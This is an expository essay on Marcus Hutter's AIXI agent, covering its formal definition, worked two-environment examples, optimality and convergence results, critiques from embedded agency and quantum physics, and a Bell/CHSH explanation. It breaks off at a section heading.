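# What AIXI assumes about histories, environments and agents, and where the assumptions fail

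## What is AIXI, and which ideas are needed to question it?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts how a sequence of data will continue when nobody knows the rule behind it. Sequential decision theory finds the best course of action over many steps when the rule is known. Hutter replaced the known rule with Solomonoff's predictor. The resulting agent begins with almost no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them while it acts, and aims to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

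Nobody can run AIXI on a computer, and researchers mostly use it as a yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats it as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. But its definition rests on assumptions that a physical agent may not meet. AIXI stands outside its environment and remains the same agent for as long as it lasts. It receives a definite record of symbols that a computer program could produce, perhaps with the help of random bits. A robot or an animal is made of the same matter as the world around it. Other parts of that world can damage or alter it, and can copy a robot's software. Matter also obeys quantum mechanics, in which measuring a thing generally changes it. We need AIXI's definition in some detail to judge whether these differences matter.

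### The interaction cycle

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle t, the agent takes an action aₜ, such as a limb movement, and the environment then returns a percept eₜ. The percept consists of an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₜ. Nonzero rewards can be rare. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a chess game that pays +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

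The history is the string of all actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. A policy assigns an action to every possible history. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also assumes that actions and percepts come from finite sets and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on another, which the agent reads. Each machine also has its own work tape, which the other cannot access.

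An environment, in this theory, is nothing more than a rule for producing percepts. It gives the probability of each possible percept, given the history h up to now and the action the agent has just taken:

ν(eₜ | h, aₜ)

The Greek letter ν (nu) stands for any environment under consideration, and μ (mu) for the true one. Multiplying these probabilities cycle by cycle gives the probability of a whole series of percepts for a given series of actions, written in the literature as ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), or ν(e|a) for short. The double bar shows that the actions are inputs. An environment assigns probabilities to percepts given the agent's actions, but not to the actions themselves.

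Because the rule may depend on the entire history, an environment can have a memory, change its behaviour after a thousand cycles, or contain other agents that learn. Most of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents with rewards, works with narrower classes of environments, such as those in which only the present state matters for what happens next.

### Complexity, semimeasures and the universal mixture

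AIXI does not know the true environment, so it considers a very large class of candidates and gives simple ones more weight. Both the class and the weighting need precise definitions.

The first idea needed is simplicity, which is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes U print x, where U is a fixed universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near one million, because no much shorter program will reproduce it. The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length of the shortest program that picks out ν from a numbered list of all the candidates. Choosing a different U changes these values by at most a constant that is the same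 for all strings.

The candidates are lower semicomputable environments. A function f is lower semicomputable if some program, given x and a number of steps k, returns a value that never decreases as k grows and that converges to f(x). The program approximates f from below without showing how close its current value is to f(x). For example, one can approximate the probability that a program made of random bits eventually halts by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding up the probability of each one that halts. The total rises toward the right answer, but a program that has not halted after a billion steps may still halt later, so the remaining error has no known bound.

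Programs that run forever are also the reason why AIXI's candidates need not be ordinary probability distributions. A program may print three percepts and then compute without end, never printing a fourth. The probabilities of the possible fourth percepts then add up to less than one. A function that allows for this is a semimeasure: the probability of a string is at least as large as the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions,

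ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa), with the sum over all symbols a.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a small example of a semimeasure in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The empty string has probability 1, and each string of n ≥ 1 bits has probability 2^−(n+1). The strings 0 and 1 therefore have probability 1/4 each, so half of the total probability is lost at the first bit. No more is lost after that. This semimeasure describes a source that, with probability 1/2, outputs nothing, and otherwise behaves like a fair coin.

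These defective candidates cannot be filtered out, because no algorithm can tell which programs compute proper probability distributions. Theorists can correct the shortfall afterwards, usually by Solomonoff normalisation. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes this method, which divides the prediction for each next symbol by the total for all possible next symbols so that the predictions add up to one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) instead interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. Leike and Hutter regard the shortfall as primarily a technical trick and hold that the definition does not depend on how it is interpreted.

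Percepts also must not depend on actions that the agent has yet to take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states this as ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₖ) = ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) whenever k > t. An environment that meets this condition is called chronological. AIXI's candidates are therefore the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, which cover everything a program with random bits could do in reply to a stream of actions, including ceasing to produce percepts.

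The universal mixture, which carries the Greek letter ξ (xi), combines all of them in one weighted sum:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), with weights w(ν) = 2^−K(ν).

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment ten bits more complex than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight, but every candidate starts with a weight above zero. An equivalent mixture, up to a constant factor, comes from feeding U coin tosses in place of a program and taking the probability that it prints the percepts e₁…eₜ when it reads the actions a₁…aₜ. The tosses produce a particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs dominate without a separate rule favouring them.

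As percepts come in, the weights shift by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the step as

new weight of ν = old weight of ν × ν(eₜ | h, aₜ) / ξ(eₜ | h, aₜ).

A candidate gains weight if it gave the actual percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The agent's action appears only to the right of the conditioning bar, so AIXI gets evidence about which environment is the true one only from the percept that follows an action, not from its choice of that action.

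*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the current definition of AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ. The same construction, applied to any countable class of environments with any positive weights, produces an agent that acts as well as its beliefs permit. AIXI is the agent produced by one particular class and one particular choice of weights.

### The formula, from left to right

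Hutter's one-line version of 2012 spells out what "optimal" means for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles. In cycle k the agent takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

where the brackets after each "max" and each Σ name the thing that varies, and the last sum runs over all programs q for which U, given q and the actions a₁…aₘ, prints exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ.

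The "arg max" on the left means that the agent evaluates the expression to its right for every action it could take now and chooses the action with the largest result. The first Σ sums over all percepts that might follow that action. For each percept, the agent then considers its best next action, then all percepts that might follow that action, and so on until the end of its life. Maximum and sum alternate because the agent will know each cycle's percept before it chooses its next action. Chess programs search in a similar way, but use the opponent's best reply instead of the sum.

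The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward along one of these imagined futures. The sum at the far right is the weight of that future. It adds 2^−ℓ(q) for each program q that would produce that future, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The past percepts e₁ to eₖ₋₁ are fixed, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed different ones. In this version, AIXI learns only by excluding programs that the history contradicts.

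The programs q are all deterministic, but the formula also covers environments with chance in them, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted collection of deterministic ones. A fair coin, for instance, corresponds to a collection of programs, each with its own list of heads and tails. Hutter relies on this equivalence. Other versions of the formula replace the fixed lifetime m with a discount, a series of factors that makes later rewards count for less, so that the agent can look ahead without an end date.

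### Two environments and two cycles

As a small example of the formula, suppose the agent lives for two cycles, each action is 0 or 1, and each percept is only a reward, also 0 or 1. There are two candidate environments. Environment A gives a reward of 1 when the action is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its program is two bits long, so its weight is 1/4. Environment B gives a reward of 1 when the action is 0, and 0 otherwise. Its program is three bits long, so its weight is 1/8. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3/8, gives the agent's initial beliefs, which are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

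If the agent begins with action 1, it receives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. Either way, it then knows which environment it is in and can get a reward of 1 in the second cycle by choosing action 1 in A or action 0 in B. Beginning with action 0 is just as informative, but it gives a first-cycle reward of 1 only in B, the less probable environment.

| First action | Total reward if A is true (2/3) | Total reward if B is true (1/3) | Expected total |
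|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5/3 |
| 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4/3 |

So AIXI chooses action 1. The one-line formula uses the raw weights without dividing by 3/8, which gives 5/8 for action 1 and 4/8 for action 0. AIXI still chooses action 1 because the ratio between the two values is the same.

The alternation of maximum and sum matters here because it lets the agent choose its second action after seeing the first reward. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, its best plan would be to choose 1 twice, which brings 2 in A and nothing in B, for an expected total of 4/3. Seeing the first reward before choosing again raises the expected total by 1/3.

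After action 1, the mixture assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of 1. When that reward arrives, Bayes' rule changes A's weight to 2/3 × 1 / (2/3) = 1 and B's to 1/3 × 0 / (2/3) = 0, so a single percept rules out B.

The first reward settles the matter only because the example is so small. If the two environments were noisy, each paying out with probability 9/10 on its favoured action and 1/10 on the other, the same reward would move the belief in A from 2/3 to 18/19, and B would remain possible. If we instead kept the original A and B and added an environment C, with a weight of 1/64, that behaves like A in the first cycle and like B in the second, the first reward would eliminate B but could not separate A from C, which would end up with probabilities 16/17 and 1/17. The full universal mixture contains infinitely many environments like C, which agree with the history so far but later depart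 from its simple continuation. No finite history excludes them all. AIXI expects the simple continuation because the contrived ones take longer to describe and so carry little weight.

### What the theorems establish

Hutter showed in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. The value of a policy in the mixture ξ is the weighted sum of its values in the environments. If a rival policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted sum would be larger than AIXI's, because every weight is positive. But AIXI is by definition the policy with the largest weighted sum, so there is no such rival.

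The theorem is correct, but it doesn't set AIXI apart, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including one that always takes the same action. Suppose two policies choose differently after some history both can reach. For either choice, some environment in the class produces that history and from then on gives full reward for that choice and none for the other, so neither policy can do at least as well as the other in every environment.

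Genewein and colleagues state the more informative sense in which AIXI is optimal. AIXI gets the highest expected reward on average over all environments, with simple environments counting for more, but it does not get the highest reward in each individual environment. This optimality is true by construction, and how much it matters depends on whether the weights are sensible. The weights depend on the choice of the universal machine U.

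A separate result is that if the true environment μ is among the candidates, the mixture's predictions of the entire future converge to the true probabilities as the history grows, with probability one. Meulemans and colleagues state this theorem, which goes back to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, for any policy that the agent follows. The theorem requires the mixture to give every series of percepts at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that μ gives it. The universal mixture meets this condition because μ is one term of the sum, so the fraction is at least its weight w(μ). Convergence is quick for simple environments, because the total prediction loss over all time stays below a quantity proportional to the logarithm of 1/w(μ), which with AIXI's weights means proportional to K(μ). The environment need not be stable or repetitive, as long as it is among the candidates.

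The guarantee covers only the history that AIXI experiences. AIXI learns what follows from the actions it takes, but may stay wrong forever about the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter show an extreme case of this with what they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π, they define an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The prior gives this environment ten times the weight of the mixture itself. While the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights, and the environment keeps 10/11 of the total. Deviating is therefore worth at most 1/11 of the maximum reward, and AIXI will follow π, predicting accurately throughout, for as long as it expects more than one tenth of the maximum reward from doing so.

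The weights behind this behaviour are legitimate universal weights, which some odd choice of U would produce. In pure prediction, an odd choice causes a bounded number of extra mistakes, and the data then correct it. An agent has no such guarantee, because its beliefs determine which data it will ever see. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat the choice of U as irrelevant in the limit, but grant that it may matter in practice. Leike and Hutter's result matters more for AIXI as an agent, because it shows that optimality is relative to the machine U, which somebody has to choose.

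Finally, AIXI is not computable, and neither is any predictor that does well in every computable environment. If a computable method could predict well in all of them, one could write a program that runs the method, waits for its prediction of the next bit, and prints the bit to which the method gives the lower probability. That program is a computable environment in which the method fails at every step. The universal mixture ξ is still lower semicomputable, which means that programs can approximate it from below. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI, which must also compare the values of actions, is harder to compute than the environments it considers.

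AIXI has computable approximations. Hutter's AIXItl uses only programs of length l that run for time t in each cycle, and needs computing time on the order of t · 2^l. Another approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the universal mixture with a much smaller class and the full search with random sampling. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

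### A few ideas from quantum mechanics

In AIXI, a percept is one symbol from a finite list, and each symbol has a probability. Quantum mechanics also assigns probabilities to outcomes from a list, but it calculates them from a different kind of state. One or two of the simplest quantum systems are enough to show how this calculation works.

A qubit is a system for which a suitable measurement has two possible outcomes, 0 and 1. The spin of an electron is an example. Physicists write |0⟩ for the state that yields outcome 0 with certainty and |1⟩ for the state that yields 1. A qubit can also be in a superposition of the two,

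α|0⟩ + β|1⟩,

where α and β are complex numbers, called amplitudes, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. The Born rule, after the physicist Max Born, turns amplitudes into probabilities: the measurement yields 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². In the state |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, for instance, each outcome has probability 1/2.

The 0/1 measurement alone cannot distinguish a qubit in the state |+⟩ from one prepared as |0⟩ or |1⟩ according to a coin toss, but a second kind of measurement can. Let |−⟩ stand for (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. An experimenter can measure whether the qubit is in |+⟩ or |−⟩, which for an electron means measuring the spin along another axis. A qubit in the state |+⟩ gives the answer "plus" every time. A qubit prepared by coin toss gives "plus" only half the time, because |0⟩ and |1⟩ are each an equal superposition of |+⟩ and |−⟩. A superposition of 0 and 1 is therefore different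 from an unknown choice between them.

Measurement also changes the state. After the outcome 0, the qubit is in the state |0⟩, whatever its earlier state, and repeating the measurement immediately gives 0 again. A qubit in the state |+⟩ is certain to give "plus" in a plus/minus measurement. But if a 0/1 measurement is made first, it leaves the qubit in |0⟩ or |1⟩, and a plus/minus measurement afterwards gives "plus" only half the time. The order of measurements therefore matters. Between measurements, an isolated system changes reversibly and deterministically. Textbook quantum mechanics does not define which physical processes count as measurements.

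Two qubits together have four basic states: |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩. If each qubit has a state of its own, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ for the first and γ|0⟩ + δ|1⟩ for the second, the amplitudes of the pair are the products αγ, αδ, βγ and βδ. Consider then the state

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

It would require αγ and βδ to both equal 1/√2, and αδ and βγ to both equal 0. This is impossible because (αγ)(βδ) and (αδ)(βγ) are the same product in a different order, but the first would equal 1/2 and the second 0. No separate states for the two qubits combine to give this joint state, and physicists call such a pair entangled. A 0/1 measurement on either qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the same measurement on the other then gives the same result, however far apart they are.

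A single qubit of the pair can be described by a density operator, a matrix that gives the outcome probabilities for every measurement on a system, even if the system is part of an entangled whole or its preparation involved chance. For each qubit in the pair above, this matrix has 1/2 in both places on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which is the same matrix as for a qubit prepared as |0⟩ or |1⟩ according to a coin toss. The two qubits' matrices do not determine the state of the pair. A pair prepared as |00⟩ or |11⟩ according to a coin toss has the same two matrices, but when an experimenter makes the plus/minus measurement on both qubits, the results always agree for the entangled pair and agree only half the time for the coin-toss pair.

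## What does AIXI assume about histories, environments and the agent?

In *Quantum AIXI*, Perrier (2025) describes AIXI's assumptions as classical, in the sense of physics before quantum mechanics: environments are deterministic or random in the ordinary way, histories are objective, and information is classical. Much of this is right, but it doesn't separate what AIXI's formula requires from what people tend to picture when they read it. If physics contradicts something the formula requires, AIXI does not describe physical agents, but it may be unaffected if physics contradicts only the picture. Some theorems about AIXI also need assumptions that the formula does not.

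| Where it enters | Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Fixed, finite alphabets | Actions and percepts come from lists that never change |
| Definition | Alternating turns | Each action brings exactly one percept, and then the agent acts again |
| Definition | One lossless record | The agent has every past action and percept, exactly as it occurred |
| Definition | A policy computed outside the environment | The environment affects the agent only by sending percepts |
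| Definition | One agent | A single policy acts in every cycle, for a single total of reward |
| Optimality proofs | A true environment μ among the candidates | One of the rules in the mixture really produces the percepts |
| Optimality proofs | Expectations under μ | Averages run over the histories that μ and the policy produce together |
| Interpretation | Definite environment states | Everything in the environment has a value before the agent observes it |
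| Interpretation | Locality | No influence travels faster than light |
| Interpretation | Passive observation | Looking at a thing reveals it without changing it |
| Interpretation | An enduring self | The agent in the last cycle is the same individual as in the first |

### What the formula cannot do without

The "arg max" in AIXI's formula picks the best action, so a best action has to exist. With infinitely many actions, it may not. For example, if action n earns a reward of 1 − 1/n, every action is worse than the next one. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes the lists of actions and percepts finite so that optimal policies exist, and suggests that it may be possible to relax this condition. The lists also have to stay the same, so a robot that acquires a new sensor can use it only if the readings arrive as symbols that were on the list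 from the start.

Turn-taking may seem unnatural because the world changes continuously, but Leike argues that a robot's electronics work in discrete steps anyway. This justifies dividing time into steps, but the formula also leaves out the time the agent needs to decide. However long the calculation takes, the next percept comes only after the next action, as in chess without a clock.

The record must be complete because AIXI considers environments in which any detail may matter later, such as one that gives a reward in cycle 1,000 for repeating the first action. Leike notes that in general nothing simpler than the whole history contains everything relevant about the past. The agent must also be able to consult the history repeatedly while it plans. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Quantum AGI*, describe this as copying the history into scratch memory and exploring possible futures there.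 Unlike an unknown quantum state, ordinary data can be copied, and this is the main practical meaning of "classical information" here. Even in Perrier's quantum version of AIXI, observations and rewards reach the agent as classical data.

An objective history is definite, permanent and the same for every observer. AIXI needs its history to be definite and permanent, because the formula permanently excludes every program that would have printed different past percepts. The history does not have to be the same for every observer, because only one agent reads it, and the formula would give the same action if somebody else recorded the same events differently.

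Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. Its actions depend on what it has perceived, but nothing that happens in the environment overwrites its policy. The mathematics expresses this by using two separate functions. For a policy π and an environment ν, the probability of a history is

π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

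where π supplies the factors for the actions and ν those for the percepts. AIXI itself has no beliefs about its own policy. When Wyeth and Hutter write the dualist assumption as a prior over both functions, they give each pair the weight 2^−K(π) · 2^−K(ν), which makes the two independent. Evidence about the environment then says nothing about the policy. For a robot this is a strange prior, because the same laws of physics govern its computer and its surroundings, and one description of both could be much shorter than two separate ones.

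The formula also assumes one agent, but only in the sense that it evaluates each action as if whoever acts in the next cycle will have the full history and maximise the same total. Similarly, in Leike's discounting, the weight of the reward in cycle k never changes as time passes, so the agent still prefers its planned action when it reaches the history it planned for. None of this requires a lasting individual. If a different machine took over in every cycle, received the whole history, applied the same formula and broke ties in the same way, the actions would be the same.

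### What the optimality proofs add

AIXI's formula contains the mixture ξ but not the true environment μ, so it gives the agent an action even if every candidate environment is false. Pareto optimality doesn't depend on μ either, and *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves it without any condition on the class of environments.

Knowing whether the agent will do well in its actual environment requires more. The same paper calls a policy self-optimising if its average reward approaches the best possible value in whichever member of the class is the true environment. It proves that the optimal policy for a mixture has this property whenever any policy does. One class with a self-optimising policy consists of environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A class has no such policy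 if it contains two environments with opposite effects for the first action. In one, action 1 leads to full reward forever and action 0 leads to none, while in the other the effects are reversed. No policy does well in both, and AIXI's class contains such pairs.

A weaker result does hold for AIXI's class. While the agent follows a policy, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, and Leike proves that its estimate of the policy's value also converges to the true value. This convergence happens with probability one under the distribution over histories that μ and the policy together determine. The theorem does not apply if the percepts come from a source outside the class.

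*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses one definition for both the true environment and the agent's model of it, as the rest of the literature generally does. This is convenient, but it also assumes, less obviously, that the world, like the agent's beliefs, is a rule that turns actions into probabilities of percepts.

*On the Computability of AIXI* describes the assumption that μ is in the class as rather weak, because the class is so large. Genewein and colleagues add that the class includes every physically possible environment if a Turing machine can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. This is a good reply to the worry that the world is too complicated or changeable for AIXI, but it does not apply to a world that contains AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable and the class contains only computable environments.

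### The classical picture, item by item

Perrier and Bennett give a longer list of the classical assumptions that they find in theories of artificial general intelligence, with AIXI as their main example. It has six parts:

1. Value definiteness: things are in definite states whether or not anyone measures them.
2. Locality and separability: no influence travels faster than light, and agent and environment are separate systems.
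3. Classical evolution: systems change deterministically or with ordinary randomness, and the uncertainty reflects ignorance.
4. Identity: a system has a definite identity and definite properties at all times.
5. Persistence: objects continue to exist through time.
6. Non-contextuality: the result of a measurement does not depend on what else is measured alongside it.

They locate value definiteness in AIXI's "definite environments ν". But ν is a rule for producing percepts, and the formula has no variable for the environment's state, so it contains nothing that could have a value before the agent looks. A theorist can add states if they are useful. Leike describes environments in which a hidden state changes with each action and generates the percepts, and shows that every environment takes this form if the "state" is the history so far. That state records only what the agent has done and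 seen, so it includes no unobserved properties.

The one-line formula adds up deterministic programs, each of which fixes in advance what the agent would perceive after any action, including actions it never takes. This resembles value definiteness, but the predetermined answers come from one way of writing the mixture. The equivalent mixture of probabilistic environments contains members that fix only probabilities.

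AIXI does not assume locality either, because its formula has no places or distances. A percept may depend on any earlier action, with no delay. The only restriction, that percepts cannot depend on later actions, concerns order in time. AIXI does assume separability, and Perrier and Bennett are right to include it, because the definition describes the agent and the environment by two functions that interact only through actions and percepts.

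The claim that AIXI assumes classical evolution is partly right. AIXI uses ordinary probabilities over definite percepts, but it has no law for how a state changes, and its calculations are the same whether the probabilities reflect ignorance or real chance. Leike allows for randomness from noise in the environment or sensors and from errors in the model.

Perrier and Bennett describe AIXI as a single, persistent algorithm with distinguishable parts, such as memory registers. AIXI's formula does require one policy throughout, but a policy is a function and has no parts. The registers would belong to any machine built to approximate AIXI.

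Perrier and Bennett also attribute to AIXI the assumptions that observation is passive and that results do not depend on their context (non-contextuality), but AIXI makes neither assumption. Suppose that the agent conducts a survey, and each action asks one or more questions. People may rate their lives as less happy if an earlier question reminded them of their health. An environment ν can represent this because its probabilities depend on the whole history, including the earlier questions. If one action asks two questions together, the answer to one may also depend on what the other is. Perrier and Bennett's stated reason is that AIXI's probabilities are objective, but an objective probability can still depend on context.

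Quantum mechanics conflicts with most of the listed assumptions, but much of the conflict is with the informal picture of AIXI rather than its formal definition. The listed assumptions that belong to the definition are the separation of agent and environment, ordinary probabilities over definite percepts, and a single policy. Whether quantum results also rule out AIXI's class of environments is a separate question.

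### Alexei and Emmy

Another criticism of AIXI, which doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, appears in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). The paper compares two imaginary agents. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into images. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He is uncertain which game he is playing, but he knows what each possible game would do next. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not in the game and nothing in it can change him.

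Emmy lives in the world that she is trying to influence. Demski and Garrabrant list four differences that follow from this:

- She has no well-defined channels for input and output.
- She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself, and may change her goals by mistake while doing so.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

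These differences are connected. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. An environment much larger than she is might also contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which outputs are hers. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as their formal model of Alexei.

It is unclear even what it means for Emmy to choose an action. Alexei can compare actions by working out what the game would do after each. Emmy's action is itself a fact about her world, and she may be able to predict it. Suppose she is certain that she will not take action A. We usually calculate the probability of an outcome B given A by dividing the probability of both by the probability of A, but here both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined. This problem doesn't arise for AIXI because actions are inputs to its environments, which assign them no probabilities.

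Demski and Garrabrant's objection overlaps with Perrier and Bennett's list on separability and the lasting agent, but the two are otherwise largely independent. A robot in a deterministic universe, where everything has a definite state at all times, would still be in Emmy's position. The objection is also more serious for AIXI because it concerns the definition and the proofs. Emmy computes her policy inside the environment, and her hypotheses cannot include the true environment.

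### AIXI as an ideal

AIXI's defenders can reply that nobody meant it as a design. Hutter presents it as a formal definition of intelligent behaviour that researchers can use to derive practical methods and to understand existing ones as approximations. Genewein and colleagues compare it with thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build a modern combustion engine. Demski and Garrabrant accept part of this. They say that AIXI gives them a real understanding of agents like Alexei, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

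The defence works against complaints about resources. AIXI needs unlimited computation and perfect memory, but so do many useful ideals, and some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power. The defence also works where the agent and its environment are nearly separate. Leike considers the dualistic model accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games.

It works less well as a claim that AIXI sets the standard for all agents, even those like Alexei. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's optimality is relative to the machine U, and Leike's thesis adds that some choices of U make every policy optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime. According to Meulemans and colleagues, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in any computable environment, but the dogmatic prior is a counterexample.

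Leike concludes that this kind of eventual success, known as asymptotic optimality, is the only standard for the general problem that is both objective and nontrivial. An agent can reach it by Thompson sampling, in which it repeatedly picks a candidate environment at random, according to the candidates' current weights, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. But asymptotic optimality is a poor ideal, because an agent that satisfies it has to try every trap in case there is a reward inside. Once the agent is caught, all its actions are equally bad and therefore count as optimal.

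The defence also doesn't answer the objection about Emmy. Faster computers and larger memories bring the quality of a machine's predictions and plans closer to AIXI's, but the machine is still part of the world, which can alter it. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, which measures an agent's intelligence by the same weighted average of rewards that AIXI maximises. Calculating the score requires a policy that stays fixed while the environments vary. If an environment can rewrite the agent, no such policy exists, and the score is undefined unless someone extends the definition. Hutter does not rely on the defence here either. *From AGI to ASI*, which he co-wrote, lists AIXI's inability to see itself as part of its environment as a shortcoming of the theory, separately from the difficulty of turning it into practical algorithms.

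## Can AIXI represent a quantum environment?

AIXI can represent a quantum environment if some program computes the probabilities of measurement results, and such programs exist. Perrier argues that AIXI cannot, because entangled systems produce correlations that no local classical model can reproduce. Perrier infers that AIXI's universal mixture gives these correlations a probability of zero. If so, AIXI could never learn to predict some ordinary laboratory experiments, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight that starts at zero. The argument rests on Bell's theorem and the Kochen-Specker theorem. Both are sound, but they exclude certain explanations of measurement results, not programs that compute the probabilities of those results.

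### Bell's theorem as a game

The simplest version of Bell's theorem is a game called CHSH, after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Two players, Alice and Bob, cannot communicate once a round begins. A referee sends a random bit x to Alice and another, y, to Bob. Alice replies with a bit a and Bob with a bit b. If x and y are both 1, the players win by giving different answers; otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. In symbols, they win if a ⊕ b = xy, where ⊕ stands for addition with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

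Suppose the players agree beforehand on an answer to each question. Let a₀ and a₁ be Alice's answers to the questions 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ Bob's. To win every round they need

a₀ ⊕ b₀ = 0, a₀ ⊕ b₁ = 0, a₁ ⊕ b₀ = 0 and a₁ ⊕ b₁ = 1.

Each answer appears twice on the left, so the left sides add up to 0, but the right sides add up to 1. At most three of the four equations can hold, so the players win at most 75% of rounds. Tossing coins doesn't help, because the players would only be choosing at random among fixed plans, none of which does better.

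Players who share the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 can beat this limit with measurements given in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*. Alice makes the 0/1 measurement if x = 0 and the plus/minus measurement if x = 1, which is the same measurement turned by 45 degrees in the plane of |0⟩ and |1⟩. Bob turns the 0/1 measurement by 22.5 degrees, towards Alice's second measurement if y = 0 and away from it if y = 1. When the two players' measurements differ by an angle θ, their results agree with probability cos²θ. The angle is 22.5 degrees in the three cases where the players need to agree and 67.5 degrees in the case where they need to differ. So whichever questions they receive, they win with probability cos²(22.5°), about 85.4%, which is the highest any quantum strategy can achieve.

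Physicists usually report a quantity S, which combines the correlations for the four pairs of settings. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) gives the winning probability as 1/2 + S/8. Answers agreed in advance allow S to reach 2, and quantum mechanics allows 2√2, or about 2.83. An imaginary device called a Popescu–Rohrlich box would reach 4 and win every round, but it still would not let Alice send Bob a message.

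Experiments agree with quantum mechanics, but for decades each of them left a loophole. The two measuring stations might have influenced each other, or the detectors might have missed so many particles that the rest were unrepresentative. Hensen and colleagues reported one of the first tests without these loopholes in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015). Their qubits were the spins of two electrons, 1.3 kilometres apart, in defects of synthetic diamonds. *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) explains that each electron emitted a photon entangled with its spin, and that the two photons then met and became entangled, which left the electrons entangled too. Light needs about 4.3 microseconds to cover 1.3 kilometres, so a measurement that finishes sooner cannot depend on a setting chosen at the same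 moment at the other end. The spins still violated a Bell inequality. Storz, Schär and colleagues report the same result for superconducting circuits, which many quantum computers use, in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* (2023).

These results rule out any account in which each outcome depends only on the local setting and on information both sides shared beforehand, provided the choice of settings is independent of that information. They still allow outcomes that exist in advance if the outcome on one side may depend on the setting on the other.

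### A square that nobody can fill in

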